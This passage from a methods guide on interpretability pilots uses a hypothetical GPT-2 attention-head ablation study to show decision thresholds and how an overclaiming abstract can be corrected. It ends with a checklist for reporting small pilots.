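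The report contains no p-value and does not explain the larger effect in template A, which has two possible explanations. Template A is the only one in which the right name comes first, and Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuits for this task depend mainly on the order of the names. The researcher also chose the head because it did well on template A, which could have inflated the effect there. The new templates can help separate the two explanations if half of them put the right name first.

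The thresholds for the next step are a compromise. If 40% of such prompts flip only when the researcher ablates head T, and none flip only for head K, the researcher would move to a larger study about a third of the time, repeat the test 58% of the time and stop by mistake 8% of the time. With a single threshold of 6, the project would end two times out of three in this case. If the true share is only 10%, the researcher would stop after the first test 89% of the time under the current plan.

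In the invented follow-up test, the difference was 6, just enough to proceed. The larger study could use 50 prompts from 50 templates, which should be enough to detect an effect half as large as the pilot's. It should also include about 20 random control heads and some prompts on which the intact model gives the right name a much higher score than the wrong one.

### The same pilot with an overclaiming abstract

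A less careful researcher could have written this abstract from the same 12 prompts:

> We discover the attention head that GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects. Ablating it destroys the model's ability to choose the right name (75% of answers flip, p = 0.016), proving that the head is necessary for the task. The effect is robust across diverse prompts and random seeds. Our findings reveal how language models keep track of who did what to whom.

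None of its numbers is a miscalculation. The problems are in the wording and in what the researcher left out.

| Overclaiming abstract | Corrected abstract | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "the attention head that GPT-2 uses" | "one attention head in GPT-2 small" | The researcher screened one layer of one model, so other heads may matter as much. |
| "uses to identify indirect objects" | "affects which name the model chooses" | The ablation changed the answer but did not show what the head computes. |
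| "destroys the model's ability" | "flipped 9 of the 12 answers" | Three answers stayed the same, and the model had only narrowly preferred the right name. |
| "75% of answers flip" | Counts for both heads | A percentage alone hides the small sample, and the control head flipped two answers. |
| "p = 0.016" | "on the other eight, the counts were 5 and 1" | The p-value includes the four prompts that the researcher used to choose the head. |
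| "proving that the head is necessary" | No equivalent | The model still chose the right name on three prompts without the head. |
| "robust across diverse prompts and random seeds" | "one trained model and three sentence patterns" | The only seed in the study selected the control head. |
| "how language models keep track of who did what to whom" | The plan for the next test | One small model and one type of sentence cannot support a claim about language models in general. |

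The error in the p-value is the easiest of these mistakes to miss. Without template A, the discordant prompts split 4 to 0 instead of 7 to 0, and p rises to 0.125. The result on templates B and C still favours the target head, but it is much weaker evidence than the abstract implies.

### A checklist for a small pilot

The essential items in this list are those that readers need to interpret the result, and most take only minutes to provide. The others usually require extra runs, more training or a second person, and some become essential when the claim is broader.

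| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Put "pilot" and the name of the model in the title | Essential |
| State the question and the larger study that the pilot is meant to inform | Essential |
| Name the model and its exact revision | Essential |
| Give the number of each kind of seed, including "none" | Essential |
| Show every template, with its number of prompts | Essential |
| Explain the number of prompts, even if the reason was convenience | Essential |
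| List the excluded prompts, the exclusion rule and when you chose it | Essential |
| Explain how you chose the component, and on which prompts | Essential |
| Name the metric, the type of ablation and the token positions | Essential |
| Include at least one control component from the same layer | Essential |
| List every analysis you tried, including those you abandoned | Essential |
| Give counts and effect sizes for each template | Essential |
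| Give an interval and say which source of variation it covers | Essential |
| Write a scope statement that includes what you did not test | Essential |
| State which result would start or stop the larger study | Essential |
| Trace every number to its run | Essential |
| Release the code and the results for every prompt, or explain why you can't | Essential |
| Write a dated plan before running the experiment | Useful if affordable |
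| Test the chosen component on new templates | Useful if affordable; essential for a claim about other prompts |
| Compare the component with about 20 random controls | Useful if affordable |
| Repeat the analysis with a second metric and type of ablation | Useful if affordable |
| Try the method on a model with a known mechanism | Useful if affordable |
| For a circuit, report its stability over resampled prompts and compare it with the tentative threshold of 0.8 | Useful if affordable |
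| For an SAE feature, train a second SAE and repeat the ablation | Useful if affordable; essential for a claim that the model has the feature |
| Repeat the experiment on other training seeds | Useful if affordable; essential for a claim about models in general |
| Ask someone else to check the numbers and the wording | Useful if affordable |
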